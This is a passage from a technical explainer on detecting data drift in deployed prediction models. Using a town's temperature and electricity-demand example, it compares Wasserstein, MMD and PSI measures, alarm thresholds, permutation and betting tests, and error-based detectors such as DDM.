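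Here x and x′ come from the reference window, and y and y′ from the current one. With a Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²) of width σ = 10°C, moving a share of 0.2 from 5°C to 15°C gives an MMD of 0.18, and moving it to 35°C gives 0.28. Moving it 1,000 degrees also gives 0.28, because readings 30 degrees apart already count as almost completely dissimilar. The kernel's width, which the user must choose, therefore sets the range over which distance affects the MMD.

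### Faulty readings and units

The Wasserstein distance has no such upper limit, so a few faulty readings can dominate it. Suppose a sensor fault adds 1,000°C to 1% of the current readings, which is fewer than two readings a week. The Wasserstein distance rises by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10°C, as much as it did when the whole town became warmer. Total variation rises by at most 0.01.

Squaring the distances makes the problem worse. Many detectors, including the one by Gentile and colleagues, use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared length of the moves. This distance is 11.8°C for the warmer town but 100°C for the faulty readings alone.

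Clipping the readings, so that anything beyond the end bins counts as part of them, limits the effect of faulty readings. Each one can then move at most 30 degrees, between 5°C and 35°C, so if 1% of readings are faulty, they add at most 0.3°C to the distance. But clipping also hides real extremes. If a tenth of the hours warm from 35°C to 45°C, the distance is 1°C without clipping and zero with it, even though the forecaster makes some of its worst errors in such heat. It is safer to set the limits where readings become physically implausible, perhaps at −30°C and 50°C for the town, and to report separately how many readings fall outside them. If faults then move 1% of readings from 15°C to the 50°C limit, they add 0.35°C.

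The result also depends on the units. A distance of 10°C is 18 degrees on the Fahrenheit scale, so any alarm threshold has to change with it. Dividing by the reference window's standard deviation removes the units. In the example, that standard deviation is 10°C, so the standardised distance is 1. The same divisor must apply to both windows, because standardising each window by its own average and spread would erase the shift. Faulty readings in the reference window can also distort the result. If 1% of its readings were 1,000 degrees too high, its standard deviation would be 100°C, and a real change of 10°C would give a standardised distance of only 0.1. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the readings, is a divisor less sensitive to such faults.

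With several variables, the units also determine how much each one counts. If the utility combines temperature in degrees with air pressure in pascals, an ordinary pressure change of 1,000 pascals will outweigh a 10-degree change in temperature. Faber and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their detector, WATCH, on a runner's log of pace and total distance covered so far. The total kept rising and dominated the Wasserstein distance, so WATCH raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found, was 0.67 on this log, while the best rival scored a perfect 1.00.

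Standardising wouldn't have solved that problem, since a running total differs from its own past whatever its units. The town's electricity meters also record a running total, so the utility should compare hourly consumption instead. Other measures have similar trouble with such columns. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reports that when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was run on each variable in an online retailer's data, it raised an alarm at every position, with or without drift, because columns resembling identification numbers always differed between the samples.

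### Several variables at once

Comparing variables one at a time can miss a change in how they vary together. Suppose half of the town's winter hours are cold and half are windy. Last winter the cold hours were windy, but this winter they are calm. The temperature histogram is the same in both winters, and so is the wind histogram. In standardised units, the old hours lie at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new ones at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The two-variable Wasserstein distance is 2, because every hour has to move 2 units along one axis.

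*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* tested this weakness on 20 artificial streams from five families, comparing the first half of each stream with the second. The distribution of the inputs stayed the same while their relation to the outcome changed. Tests that compared histograms one variable at a time, including PSI, detected none of the changes in four families, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data had been generated. Kernel distances and a simplified Wasserstein distance detected the change in every stream. These tests treated the outcome as one more variable, so the utility could use them only once it knew the true demand.

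The full Wasserstein distance becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With more than two continuous variables, its sampling error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of readings and d the number of variables. Halving the error with ten variables would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many readings, compared with four times as many for a single variable. Computing time grows in proportion to n³ log n, according to *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), so doubling the window makes the calculation take more than eight times as long.

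They instead use the *sliced Wasserstein distance*, which reduces the problem to many one-variable comparisons. The program draws a random direction θ of length 1 and turns each observation x into a single number, θ·x, which is a weighted sum of its variables. It then calculates the ordinary one-variable distance between the two windows, repeats this for L directions and averages the results:

SW = (1/L) Σ_l W(reference projected on θ_l, current projected on θ_l).

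For each direction, the main work is sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n. (Jacob and colleagues average squared distances, but the idea is the same.)

In the wind example, projecting onto the temperature axis or the wind axis gives a distance of zero. Projecting onto the diagonal between them gives 1.41, because last winter's hours all land at 0 while this winter's land at −1.41 and 1.41. The average over all directions is about 0.75, so slicing detects the changed correlation, although this average is well below the full distance of 2.

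The loss is greater when only one of many variables changes. Suppose the utility monitors 100 independent, standardised variables and the average of one rises by 1. Along a random direction, the typical shift is only 0.1, about the same as the chance difference between the averages of two one-week windows. Averaging over many directions makes the result steadier, but the shift is still harder to see than in the variable's own histogram, where it is nine times the chance difference. Using both methods makes sense because single-variable histograms miss changed correlations and slicing can hide a change in one variable.

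A *projected Wasserstein distance* measures the difference between the windows along the direction, or small set of directions, in which they differ most. In the wind example, that direction would be the diagonal and the distance would be 1.41. Because searching for the largest difference also picks up differences due to chance, the result must be compared with results from the same search on drift-free data. Jacob and colleagues describe random projections as a trade-off between computation and statistical performance, and cite evidence that they don't always improve drift detection.

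### How much the formula matters

The study of metric choices that Hinder and colleagues published in 2022 found that the formula hardly affected detection, but it didn't include the Wasserstein distance, so it doesn't show that these distinctions are unimportant. For histograms, it compared total variation, the Hellinger distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Jensen–Shannon metric, a variant of that divergence. All four use only the bin shares, so their similar performance is not surprising. The study also tested MMD and a measure based on each observation's nearest neighbours, which use distances between observations, but it paired these with different ways of summarising the data.

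The experiments used four artificial streams (rotating hyperplane, SEA, STAGGER and one made from random clusters of points) and real data on electricity prices, forest cover and weather. The researchers drew observations from two different concepts in the artificial streams, and from before and after a chosen date in the real data. For the real data, they first used a statistical test to confirm that the two batches differed. They ranked each sample with drift against its shuffled copy, and also measured how well the best possible threshold could separate the two kinds of sample.

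A method that ranks samples well can still classify them poorly with a threshold. On the weather data, MMD ranked the sample with drift higher in 80% of runs, but even the best threshold classified only 65% of samples correctly. This is because a single threshold has to work across all runs, whereas the ranking compares each sample only with its own copy. The decision trees that ranked best on these data classified 84% of samples correctly. They were also the only method that still worked when the researchers added irrelevant noise variables to the electricity data.

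MMD did no better than guessing on the rotating hyperplane (50%) and only slightly better on SEA (54%). In theory, with a suitable kernel, it responds to any difference between two distributions. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, it found the changes in SEA streams using windows of 5,000 observations, whereas the samples in the 2022 study had 150 in total. This difference in sample size is the most likely explanation for the different results. A formula that can detect a change in principle may still need far more data than an operator can collect before the next change.

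### Wasserstein detectors in practice

WATCH, also from 2022, applies a multivariate Wasserstein distance directly. It keeps a store of past observations and compares each new batch with it. If the distance exceeds a set multiple of the largest distance between the store and any batch already in it, WATCH reports a change, discards the store and starts a new one from that batch. Otherwise it adds the batch to the store. It approximates the distance to save time.

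Faber and colleagues tested WATCH on nine datasets with between 2 and 784 variables. When they chose the best settings for each method on each dataset, WATCH had the highest average F1 score, 0.84, ahead of 0.80 for BOCPD, a Bayesian detector. With default settings, WATCH scored 0.49 and BOCPD 0.56. The default results are more relevant to a utility setting up a new detector, because it has no record of true change points to tune against.

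Having many variables isn't always a problem. On a sequence of 131 handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, WATCH scored 0.90 and the next-best method 0.71. Different digits look very different, so the changes were large enough to stand out from the sampling error. On data from gas sensors with 128 variables, WATCH scored 0.60, slightly below the best method's 0.63. The researchers suspect that only a few variables had changed and that the others diluted the difference.

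More recent detectors need less computation. Jacob and colleagues combine the sliced distance with a threshold that adapts to recent data, and report at least 48% fewer false alarms on average than other popular methods. On a series of room-occupancy measurements, their detector raised 4 false alarms, while each of three rival methods raised 11 or 12. Their detector also misses some real changes because it is conservative.

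Slicing can also help find the cause of a change. Each direction is a weighted combination of the variables, so the weights in the directions with the largest distances suggest which variables have changed. Jacob and colleagues tested this by shifting 10 of 50 variables by random amounts. The method correctly identified 68% of the changed variables when the shifts were at most 0.2, and 95% when they could be as large as 2. A list of variables that may have changed might be more useful to the utility than the distance itself.

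*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* tested the sliced distance on a much larger scale, using 137.5 million rows from the retailer Trendyol. The data had no suitable outcomes, so the researchers created artificial ones and changed their relation to the inputs. They compared 50 successive portions of the data with a fixed reference. When the change affected 5–10% of outcomes, the sliced distance tracked the size of the drift fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82, but MMD did better, with 0.94. The sliced distance also gave false alarms in about 10% of the drift-free portions, compared with 3% for MMD. These rates are not quite comparable, because the researchers set MMD's threshold using drift-free data but used a fixed threshold for the sliced distance. When the change affected less than 0.6% of outcomes, neither measure was reliable.

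Gentile and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to divide a completed recording into segments. At each point they measure the distance between the observations just before it and those just after, then look for change points where this distance is unusually large. They handle each variable separately to avoid the difficulties of high dimensions, so their method can't detect a change that affects only the correlation between variables. They then group similar segments by their Wasserstein distance, which could also help match new data to a stored model.

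On artificial data with 38 changes, the method reported 38, and on average 89% of them were close enough to a true change to count as correct. The method was less accurate on a recording of underwater sound, where the researchers compared how the sound's power was distributed over frequencies. A measure based on distance suits this comparison because a tone that rises slightly in pitch moves its power only to nearby frequencies. The recording contained 31 changes, and the method reported 36. Averaged over tolerances from about 0.1 to 1 second, 51% of the reports were correct, and the method found 60% of the true changes.

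The method had the most trouble with a simulated molecule that switched rapidly between states, some of which lasted only about a dozen observations. Long windows mixed several states, and short ones gave poor estimates of each distribution.

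## Setting the alarm threshold and avoiding false alarms

A detector's alarm threshold should be set so that the distance between two windows of data rarely exceeds it when there is no drift. This requires knowing how far apart two such windows can be by chance.

### Why windows differ without drift

Suppose that in the long run 40% of hours are colder than 15°C. In a week of 168 independent readings, the share below 15°C has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 168), or 3.8 percentage points, so two weeks without drift will often differ by several points. The same happens at every other temperature. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains that the share below a given temperature has variance F(1 − F)/n, where F is the long-run share and n is the number of readings. The chance gaps between two weeks can't cancel in the Wasserstein distance, so it is practically never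 zero, even without drift.

With a single variable, this chance distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many readings. If temperatures are spread evenly over a range of 40°C, it averages about 3.6°C for two one-day windows, 1.4°C for two one-week windows and 0.7°C for two four-week windows. Lengthening only the reference window helps less. Comparing one week with a whole year still gives about 1.0°C. With many variables, the distance shrinks far more slowly, a problem that *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) calls the curse of dimensionality.

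A threshold is therefore valid only for particular window lengths.

### Shuffling the readings

A *permutation test* uses the data themselves to find out what chance can do. If nothing has changed and the readings are independent, it is pure luck which reading fell in which window. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between the two real windows.
2. Put all the readings in one pool and deal them at random into two new windows of the original sizes.
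3. Compute the distance between the new windows, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the *p-value*, and the detector raises an alarm if it is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

In the earlier example, the distance between the windows 8, 12, 15 and 21°C and 10, 13, 20 and 25°C was 3°C. There are 70 ways to split the eight readings into two windows of four, few enough to check them all. Every split gives a distance of at least 3°C, so the p-value is 1 and the gap is no evidence of drift. If the first window had held the four lowest readings and the second the four highest, the distance would have been 9.5°C. Only that split and the same split with the windows swapped reach 9.5°C, so the p-value would be 2/70, or about 3%.

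The readings from two full weeks can be split in far too many ways to try them all, so the program can try 999 random splits and add the real one to make 1,000. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.1%. According to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), the test controls the false-alarm rate exactly, whichever distance formula the user chooses, if the readings are independent and all come from the same distribution.

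### Simulating a threshold

The utility can also calculate a threshold in advance. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a recipe for banks, which need to know whether new customers still resemble those behind their credit-scoring models. For the town, it works like this:

1. Take the reference shares, say 25% cold, 55% mild and 20% hot hours, and draw 168 imaginary readings with those probabilities.
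2. Compute the distance between their histogram and the reference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the distances.
4. For a 5% false-alarm rate, set the threshold at the value that 95% of the distances stay below.

With two bins, cold and not cold, the result is easy to check by hand. The simulated share of cold hours varies around 25% with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, so the threshold for total variation is about 6.5 points.

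This recipe treats the reference shares as exact, which is reasonable if they come from several years of data. A one-week reference has its own sampling error, so the simulation has to draw both windows, which raises the threshold to about 9.3 points.

In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) draw from the stored reference observations instead of a histogram, which also works with many variables. In each round, the program randomly splits the observations into a reference set and a test window as long as the one in live use. The two parts must not overlap, because shared observations would make them look too similar and the threshold would be too low.

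Many analysts skip the simulation and use a rule of thumb. For PSI, a common rule treats values below 0.1 as stable and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial change. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the rule takes no account of the sample size or the number of bins. PDtoolkit's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a function for the programming language R, offers an approximate 5% threshold that does. For windows of n and m readings and b bins, it is

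(1/n + 1/m) × [(b − 1) + 1.645 √(2(b − 1))].

With ten bins, the chance level is 0.19 for two one-week windows and 0.004 for two one-year windows. A fixed limit of 0.25 is close to the chance level for the weekly windows but nearly 70 times the chance level for the yearly ones.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows that a fixed limit can cause many false alarms when samples are small. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing each day's batch at random from a dataset about people's incomes, with 14 variables. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on 12.2 days on average with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200. The result for the smallest batches is consistent with the formula, whose first term is the average PSI that chance produces. For 50 records against a large reference, this term is about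 9/50 = 0.18 for each variable, just below the limit.

### Detectable differences that don't matter

Very large windows have the opposite problem of making trivial changes detectable. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of a bank's 100,000 customers when it builds a model and 50.5% of another 100,000 when it reviews the model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so almost any threshold would produce an alarm, even though few analysts would consider the population unstable.

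The researchers also suggest calculating an *effect size*, |P − q| / √(q(1 − q)), where q is the old share and P the new one. It doesn't depend on the number of customers. Here it is 0.01. They suggest treating a shift as important in practice if the weighted average effect size over the bins is above 0.1.

The utility can choose a more meaningful minimum because it knows how temperature affects demand. Suppose it had a million independent temperature readings in each window, with a standard deviation of 5°C. A warming of 0.03°C would be over 4 standard errors. But if demand changes by at most 2 MW per degree, that warming would change average demand by at most 0.06 MW. A sensible rule would require both a small p-value and a Wasserstein distance of at least, say, 0.5°C before raising an alarm, since a shift of that size could change average demand by up to 1 MW.

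A large p-value doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Two one-day windows differ by an average of 3.6°C through chance alone, so a real change of 2°C could easily go unnoticed.

### Many variables and many days

If the utility tests 30 independent variables, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Testing each variable at 0.17% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it makes the detector less sensitive. An average now has to move by 3.1 standard errors, rather than 2.0, to trigger an alarm. The chance of detecting the factory closure, which lowered demand by 3.4 standard errors, falls from over 90% to about 60%.

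The correction is stricter than necessary when variables carry much the same information, such as temperatures from neighbouring weather stations. A permutation test can allow for this by shuffling whole hours, keeping each hour's variables together, and recording the largest of the 30 standardised distances after each shuffle. A threshold set from these maxima covers all the variables at once.

Singh's detailed results show the same number of alarms with and without the Bonferroni correction for every test Singh tried it on, so they don't support the paper's claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. There were also few false alarms to remove, since the uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on at most 0.4 days out of 30, while even a single test a day at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms over that period.

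Repeating a test over time also adds false alarms. A daily test at the 1% level gives about 3.7 false alarms a year on average (365 × 0.01). To expect only one in ten years, the utility would have to test at the 0.027% level, and an average would have to move by 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.6 to trigger an alarm.

Overlapping windows change the timing of false alarms. If each daily test uses the past seven days, successive windows share six of them, so one unusual day stays in the window for a week. The expected number of days with a false alarm is still 3.7 a year, but they come in clusters, so the wait for the first one is longer than the nominal rate suggests. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, measured this by running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every new observation, with a threshold that a single test would exceed once in 1,000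 times. On average, the first false alarm took 11 times the nominal 1,000 steps with a window of 100 observations, and 72 times with a window of 500.

A detector that raises false alarms less often than its operator intended is also less sensitive than intended. An operator who can accept a false alarm every 1,000 steps could lower the threshold and find real changes sooner. Cobb and colleagues calculate suitable thresholds by simulating whole streams without drift. At each step, the program discards the simulated streams that have already produced an alarm, then sets the next threshold so that the desired fraction of the rest exceed it. The thresholds vary at first, but stay constant once the tests have covered a full window length.

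### Tests that stay valid at every step

Other methods let the utility check after every reading without adjusting for the number of checks. They work like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that drift has occurred. Without drift, the bets are fair, so the gambler's wealth neither rises nor falls on average. After t bets it is

M_t = (1 + λ₁Z₁)(1 + λ₂Z₂) … (1 + λ_tZ_t),

where Z is the payoff of a bet and λ its size and direction, which the program chooses from past data. The probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α if there is no drift. With α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm at $100, and the 1% risk covers its whole lifetime rather than a single day. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a general version of this guarantee, along with a simple algorithm.

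The difficulty is to make the bets fair when nobody knows the true distribution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve this by ranking each new reading among a fixed set of n reference readings. Three reference temperatures, for example, leave four possible positions for a new one, each with a probability of 1/4. If the first new reading is the warmest of all, the probability that the next will also be above all three rises to 2/5, because the reference readings may just have been unusually cool. In general, the probability of position j at step t is

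(1 + number of earlier new readings in position j) / (n + t).

Payoffs based on these probabilities are fair, whatever the distribution, but the user still has to choose one. A payoff that rewards high ranks can detect warming, but it misses a symmetrical increase in hot and cold hours. A payoff that rewards ranks far from the middle can detect that increase. Kuang and Xia split the initial stake equally between the two, so the detector has at least half the wealth it would have had by using only the better payoff.

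The method needs a long reference. If the distribution changes at the start of monitoring, the average payoff falls roughly in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it halves once there are as many new readings as reference readings. As new readings accumulate, the test becomes less able to distinguish the new pattern from one that the small reference failed to capture. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a fixed reference size, every method with this kind of guarantee has limited power.

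A change that comes late can also take longer to detect. Suppose bets gain 5% per reading after the change. Wealth then grows from $1 to $100 in 95 readings, but if earlier losses have reduced it to 10 cents, reaching $100 takes 142. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this delay by staking a new $1 at every step and combining the results. This controls the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one. If the detector adds up the wealth from all its bets, an alarm threshold of $8,760 gives an average of at least 8,760 hours, or one year, before a false alarm.

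In experiments in *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect drift. Controlling false alarms also doesn't ensure that a test finds harmful changes. In simulations for *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), an earlier kind of betting test detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% in only a small fraction of runs.

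### When neighbouring readings are alike

The calculations so far assume independent readings, but one hour's demand is usually close to the last. Suppose the correlation between successive hours is ρ = 0.9, and falls to 0.81 after two hours, 0.73 after three and so on. For estimating an average, the week's 168 readings are then worth only about

168 × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 168 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 9

independent ones. With a standard deviation of 8 MW, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of about 3.8 MW, not the 0.9 MW calculated earlier. The 3 MW factory closure, which seemed easy to detect, is now less than one standard error. A 5% test that assumes independence would raise an alarm whenever the averages differed by more than 1.7 MW. Without any drift, this would happen in about two comparisons out of three.

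An ordinary permutation test has the same fault. Shuffling scatters the hours of a warm spell across both windows, so the shuffled windows are much more alike than two real weeks would be. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* shows that permutation tests for correlation between successive values can have false-alarm rates far from their nominal level, even in very large samples. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) addresses a similar problem in tests for a trend with a version that becomes accurate in large samples if the dependence fades quickly enough.

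*Block permutation* shuffles whole days or weeks, which keeps neighbouring hours together. The blocks have to be longer than the dependence lasts, so there are few of them. Two weeks of data contain 14 one-day blocks, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, but one-day blocks are too short if a heatwave lasts several days. Eight one-week blocks are safer, but they can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways. The smallest possible p-value is then about 3%, so a test at 1% could never raise an alarm. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) discusses a related test for whether two series are linked. The test shifts one series in time, which leaves its internal order almost intact.

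Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2026), in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces*, set an alarm threshold that accounts for dependence between observations. Their method compares new data with a historical baseline using distances such as maximum mean discrepancy, and they apply it to electricity-market curves, among other data. Its control of false alarms is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate as the amount of data grows, so a utility with little historical data can't fully rely on it.

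Real data can also contain changes that no correction for dependence will remove. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors whose thresholds had been set on shuffled data. On two real streams in their original order, with no drift added, the detectors had false-alarm rates of 68–99%. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed these alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the changes that the researchers added. Adjusting for dependence explained only part of the excess alarms. The researchers attribute the rest to real drift already in the streams, so some of the "false" alarms were probably correct.

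### Seasonal false alarms

Seasons make adjacent windows differ even when the yearly pattern hasn't changed. Suppose the town's average temperature rises smoothly from 3°C in January to 19°C in July. In April it climbs by nearly 1°C a week, so two adjacent four-week windows differ by almost 4°C. A detector that compares them will raise an alarm every spring. If its threshold were high enough to prevent these alarms, it would also miss an unusual 3°C change in July.

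Comparing this April with last April removes the seasonal difference, but it requires at least a year of data, and one April can be much warmer than another. If April averages have a standard deviation of 1.5°C from year to year, the difference between two Aprils has a standard deviation of 2.1°C, no matter how many readings each month contains. Comparing this April with the average of the past ten reduces this to 1.6°C, but the older years may be out of date for demand because they came before the heat pumps.

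*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) proposes a more general solution, in which the user names a context that may change, such as the time of day or the season. The detector then raises an alarm only for differences that the change in context doesn't explain. In one example, a model was trained on both day and night images. A batch of night images differs from this mixed reference but may be normal for night. In this simple case, comparing the batch with only the night images in the reference is enough. If the mix of contexts changes, perhaps from mostly day to mostly night, the comparison must also adjust for the new proportions.

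The utility can also remove the seasonal pattern before testing, either by subtracting the usual demand for that hour and time of year or by testing the forecaster's errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW and a correlation of 0.3 between successive hours, falling off as before. A week of errors then gives as much information about the average as about 90 independent readings. The difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of 0.3 MW, so the 3 MW change from the factory closure is obvious.

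Day-ahead forecasts are unlikely to do quite as well, because an unexpected event can affect all the forecasts already made for the next 24 hours, making their errors more alike. The errors also can't be calculated until the actual values are known. If the forecaster is always less accurate in winter, the errors will have their own seasonal pattern. Cobb and Van Looveren make a similar point about image classifiers, whose accuracy may vary predictably with the light.

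### A comparison with a periodic mean

A mismatched threshold can distort a comparison between detectors. In *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification*, Bandyopadhyay, Bose and Roy Chowdhury (2025) compared their detector with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Wasserstein distance and PSI. In one experiment, they drew a stream of 500 values from a normal distribution whose mean cycled with an amplitude of 0.5 and a period of 250 steps, then compared windows of 15 or 25 values at successive steps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein methods raised alarms very often, and PSI raised few. The researchers concluded that false alarms made the alternatives impractical.

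But they had simulated the Wasserstein threshold with the wrong sample size. They drew pairs of samples, each with 50 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and set the threshold at the distance that 95% of pairs stayed below. Chance distances are larger between smaller samples, so the threshold was too low by a factor of √(50/15) ≈ 1.8 for windows of 15 and √(50/25) ≈ 1.4 for windows of 25. With the same standard deviation and no drift, the method would raise an alarm in roughly half of comparisons between windows of 15 and a quarter of those between windows of 25, instead of 5%.

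These estimates assume that both windows have the same length, but the paper is unclear about this. Its instructions begin with a growing reference window and end with one about as long as the current window. If the reference window kept growing, the mismatch would shrink to a factor of about 1.3 for windows of 15 and almost disappear for windows of 25.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms need a different explanation, because that test accounts for the actual window sizes. The experiment made about 450 to 470 overlapping comparisons, so a 5% test could produce over 20 alarms even without drift. The mean also moved in a regular cycle, so whether the alarms were false depends on whether such a cycle counts as drift. The researchers call the definition of drift subjective in this case.

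PSI had a much stricter threshold. The researchers used PDtoolkit's formula, which, with ten bins, gives a threshold of about 2.1 for two windows of 15 readings and 1.3 for two windows of 25. Both are higher than the PSI of 0.91 for the town's 10°C warming. A high threshold is appropriate when each bin holds only about two readings, but PSI could then miss large changes, so its small number of alarms is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

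A fairer comparison would use data with the normal cycle, and the actual window lengths, to set thresholds that give every method the same false-alarm rate. The researchers could then add a change that isn't part of the cycle and see which method detected it soonest.

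## Detecting a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes

An alarm based on temperatures alone can detect a change in the weather, but not a change in the demand that a given temperature leads to. The town's heat pumps have raised demand in cold hours from 60 to 64 MW but left the temperature histogram unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new histograms is zero, as is every other distance between them.

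Whether an input test raises an alarm depends only on the temperatures. The heat pumps don't affect the temperatures, so they can't change the probability of an alarm. Two weeks of temperatures will differ by chance, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm in 5% of comparisons both before and after the installation. A longer window or a better distance formula can't change this, and more inputs can help only if one of them changes too, as the number of heat pumps would. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, therefore classify a change in P(Y|X) alone as "unobservable" without the true outcomes, which the literature calls *labels*.

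Input tests can also raise alarms when the forecaster is working well. If the hot summer only adds hours between 22°C and 30°C, where the forecaster has learned the correct relation, the forecasts are as accurate as before. The alarm is correct, since P(X) has changed, but the utility doesn't need to repair the forecaster.

### Harmful and harmless drift

An operator may care less about whether the distribution has changed than about whether the predictions have become worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* bases its definition of harm on the model's *risk*, meaning its expected loss. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than an insignificant amount, and benign otherwise, so a shift that improves the predictions is benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) writes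 the condition for harm as

R̄_t > R_0 + ε,

where R_0 is the risk under the original distribution, R̄_t is the average risk over the first t steps of use, and ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses.

Suppose the town's forecast errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 MW. The average absolute error is then 1.6 MW, and with a tolerance of 0.5 MW the limit is 2.1 MW. The hot summer leaves the average at 1.6 MW. The heat pumps raise it to 4.0 MW in cold hours and 2.2 MW over the year, which is above the limit, so they count as harmful. But in a warm year with only 15% cold hours, the average would be about 2.0 MW, and they would count as harmless. If mistakes in cold weather are expensive, the utility should set a separate limit for cold hours.

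Averaging from the start of monitoring also slows detection. If the first 5,000 hours are normal, the running average takes about 1,300 cold hours with the heat pumps, or 54 days' worth, to exceed the limit. Larger increases in risk take less time to detect. For one type of detector, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase.

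Calculating the risk directly requires outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that uses only inputs and still aims to raise an alarm only when a shift increases the model's errors. Such a test could be useful if many more hours were above 30°C, where the forecaster is known to be inaccurate. But it can't detect the harm from the heat pumps, because it uses only temperatures.

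### Why no detector works on every stream

Outcomes are necessary for detecting a change in P(Y|X) alone, but they don't guarantee success. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, compare two problems. With enough data, a suitable detector can find any change in P(X), or in the joint distribution P(X,Y). No detector can do the same for every change in P(Y|X). (The paper calls both of the solvable cases "unsupervised", although a test on P(X,Y) needs outcomes.)

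The utility has to compare demand at the same temperature before and after a possible change. Exact temperatures rarely recur, so it has to group similar ones. If it compares all hours below 10°C, and they averaged 6°C last winter but 2°C this winter, demand will be higher this winter even without heat pumps. Narrower bands reduce this problem but contain fewer readings. The utility can solve the problem if it can make assumptions about the data, for example that they follow a normal distribution.

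Most detectors that use outcomes monitor the model's errors rather than the relationship between inputs and outcomes itself. They can therefore miss real changes or raise false alarms. Suppose the forecaster has been predicting 60 MW for cold hours when the true average was 58 MW, and the heat pumps raise the true average to 62 MW. The average forecast error goes from 2 MW too high to 2 MW too low, so a detector that monitors only the size of that error misses the change.

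In this case, the direction of the error would reveal the drift, but with classifiers there may be no such clue. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) constructs a stream with two clusters of points, each containing both classes. The data then move so that the existing classifier's error rate stays the same, although a retrained classifier could in theory reach perfect accuracy. A detector based on the error rate raises no alarm, so it doesn't trigger retraining.

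Hinder and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every family of classifiers with limited complexity. A simple version of their argument uses ten temperatures and rules of the form "demand is high below this cut-off and low above it". Demand can be high or low at each temperature, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labelings. There are only 11 rules, and each makes between 0 and 10 mistakes, so there are at most 121 combinations of a rule and a number of mistakes. Many labelings must therefore have the same best rule and the same number of mistakes. If the stream switches between two of these labelings, P(Y|X) changes, but the best rule and its error rate do not.

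Errors can also rise without concept drift if the model is too simple for the whole range of inputs, as with the straight line fitted to the town's hot hours.

The researchers recommend first checking for a change in the joint distribution, then testing separately whether P(Y|X) has changed. For the second step, the utility could calculate the average error (actual demand minus forecast) in each temperature band. An average of +4 MW in every band below 10°C would suggest that the heat pumps are the cause. A positive average only above 30°C would more likely come from the straight line's poor fit in extreme heat.

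### The drift detection method

The *drift detection method*, or DDM, is one of the earliest error-based detectors. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) designed it for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. To use it, the utility could count a forecast as wrong if it misses by more than 3.3 MW. In normal conditions, when forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW, 10% of forecasts would count as wrong.

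After i predictions, DDM calculates the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error,

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).

It also stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p_i + s_i was lowest. The two signals are

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min

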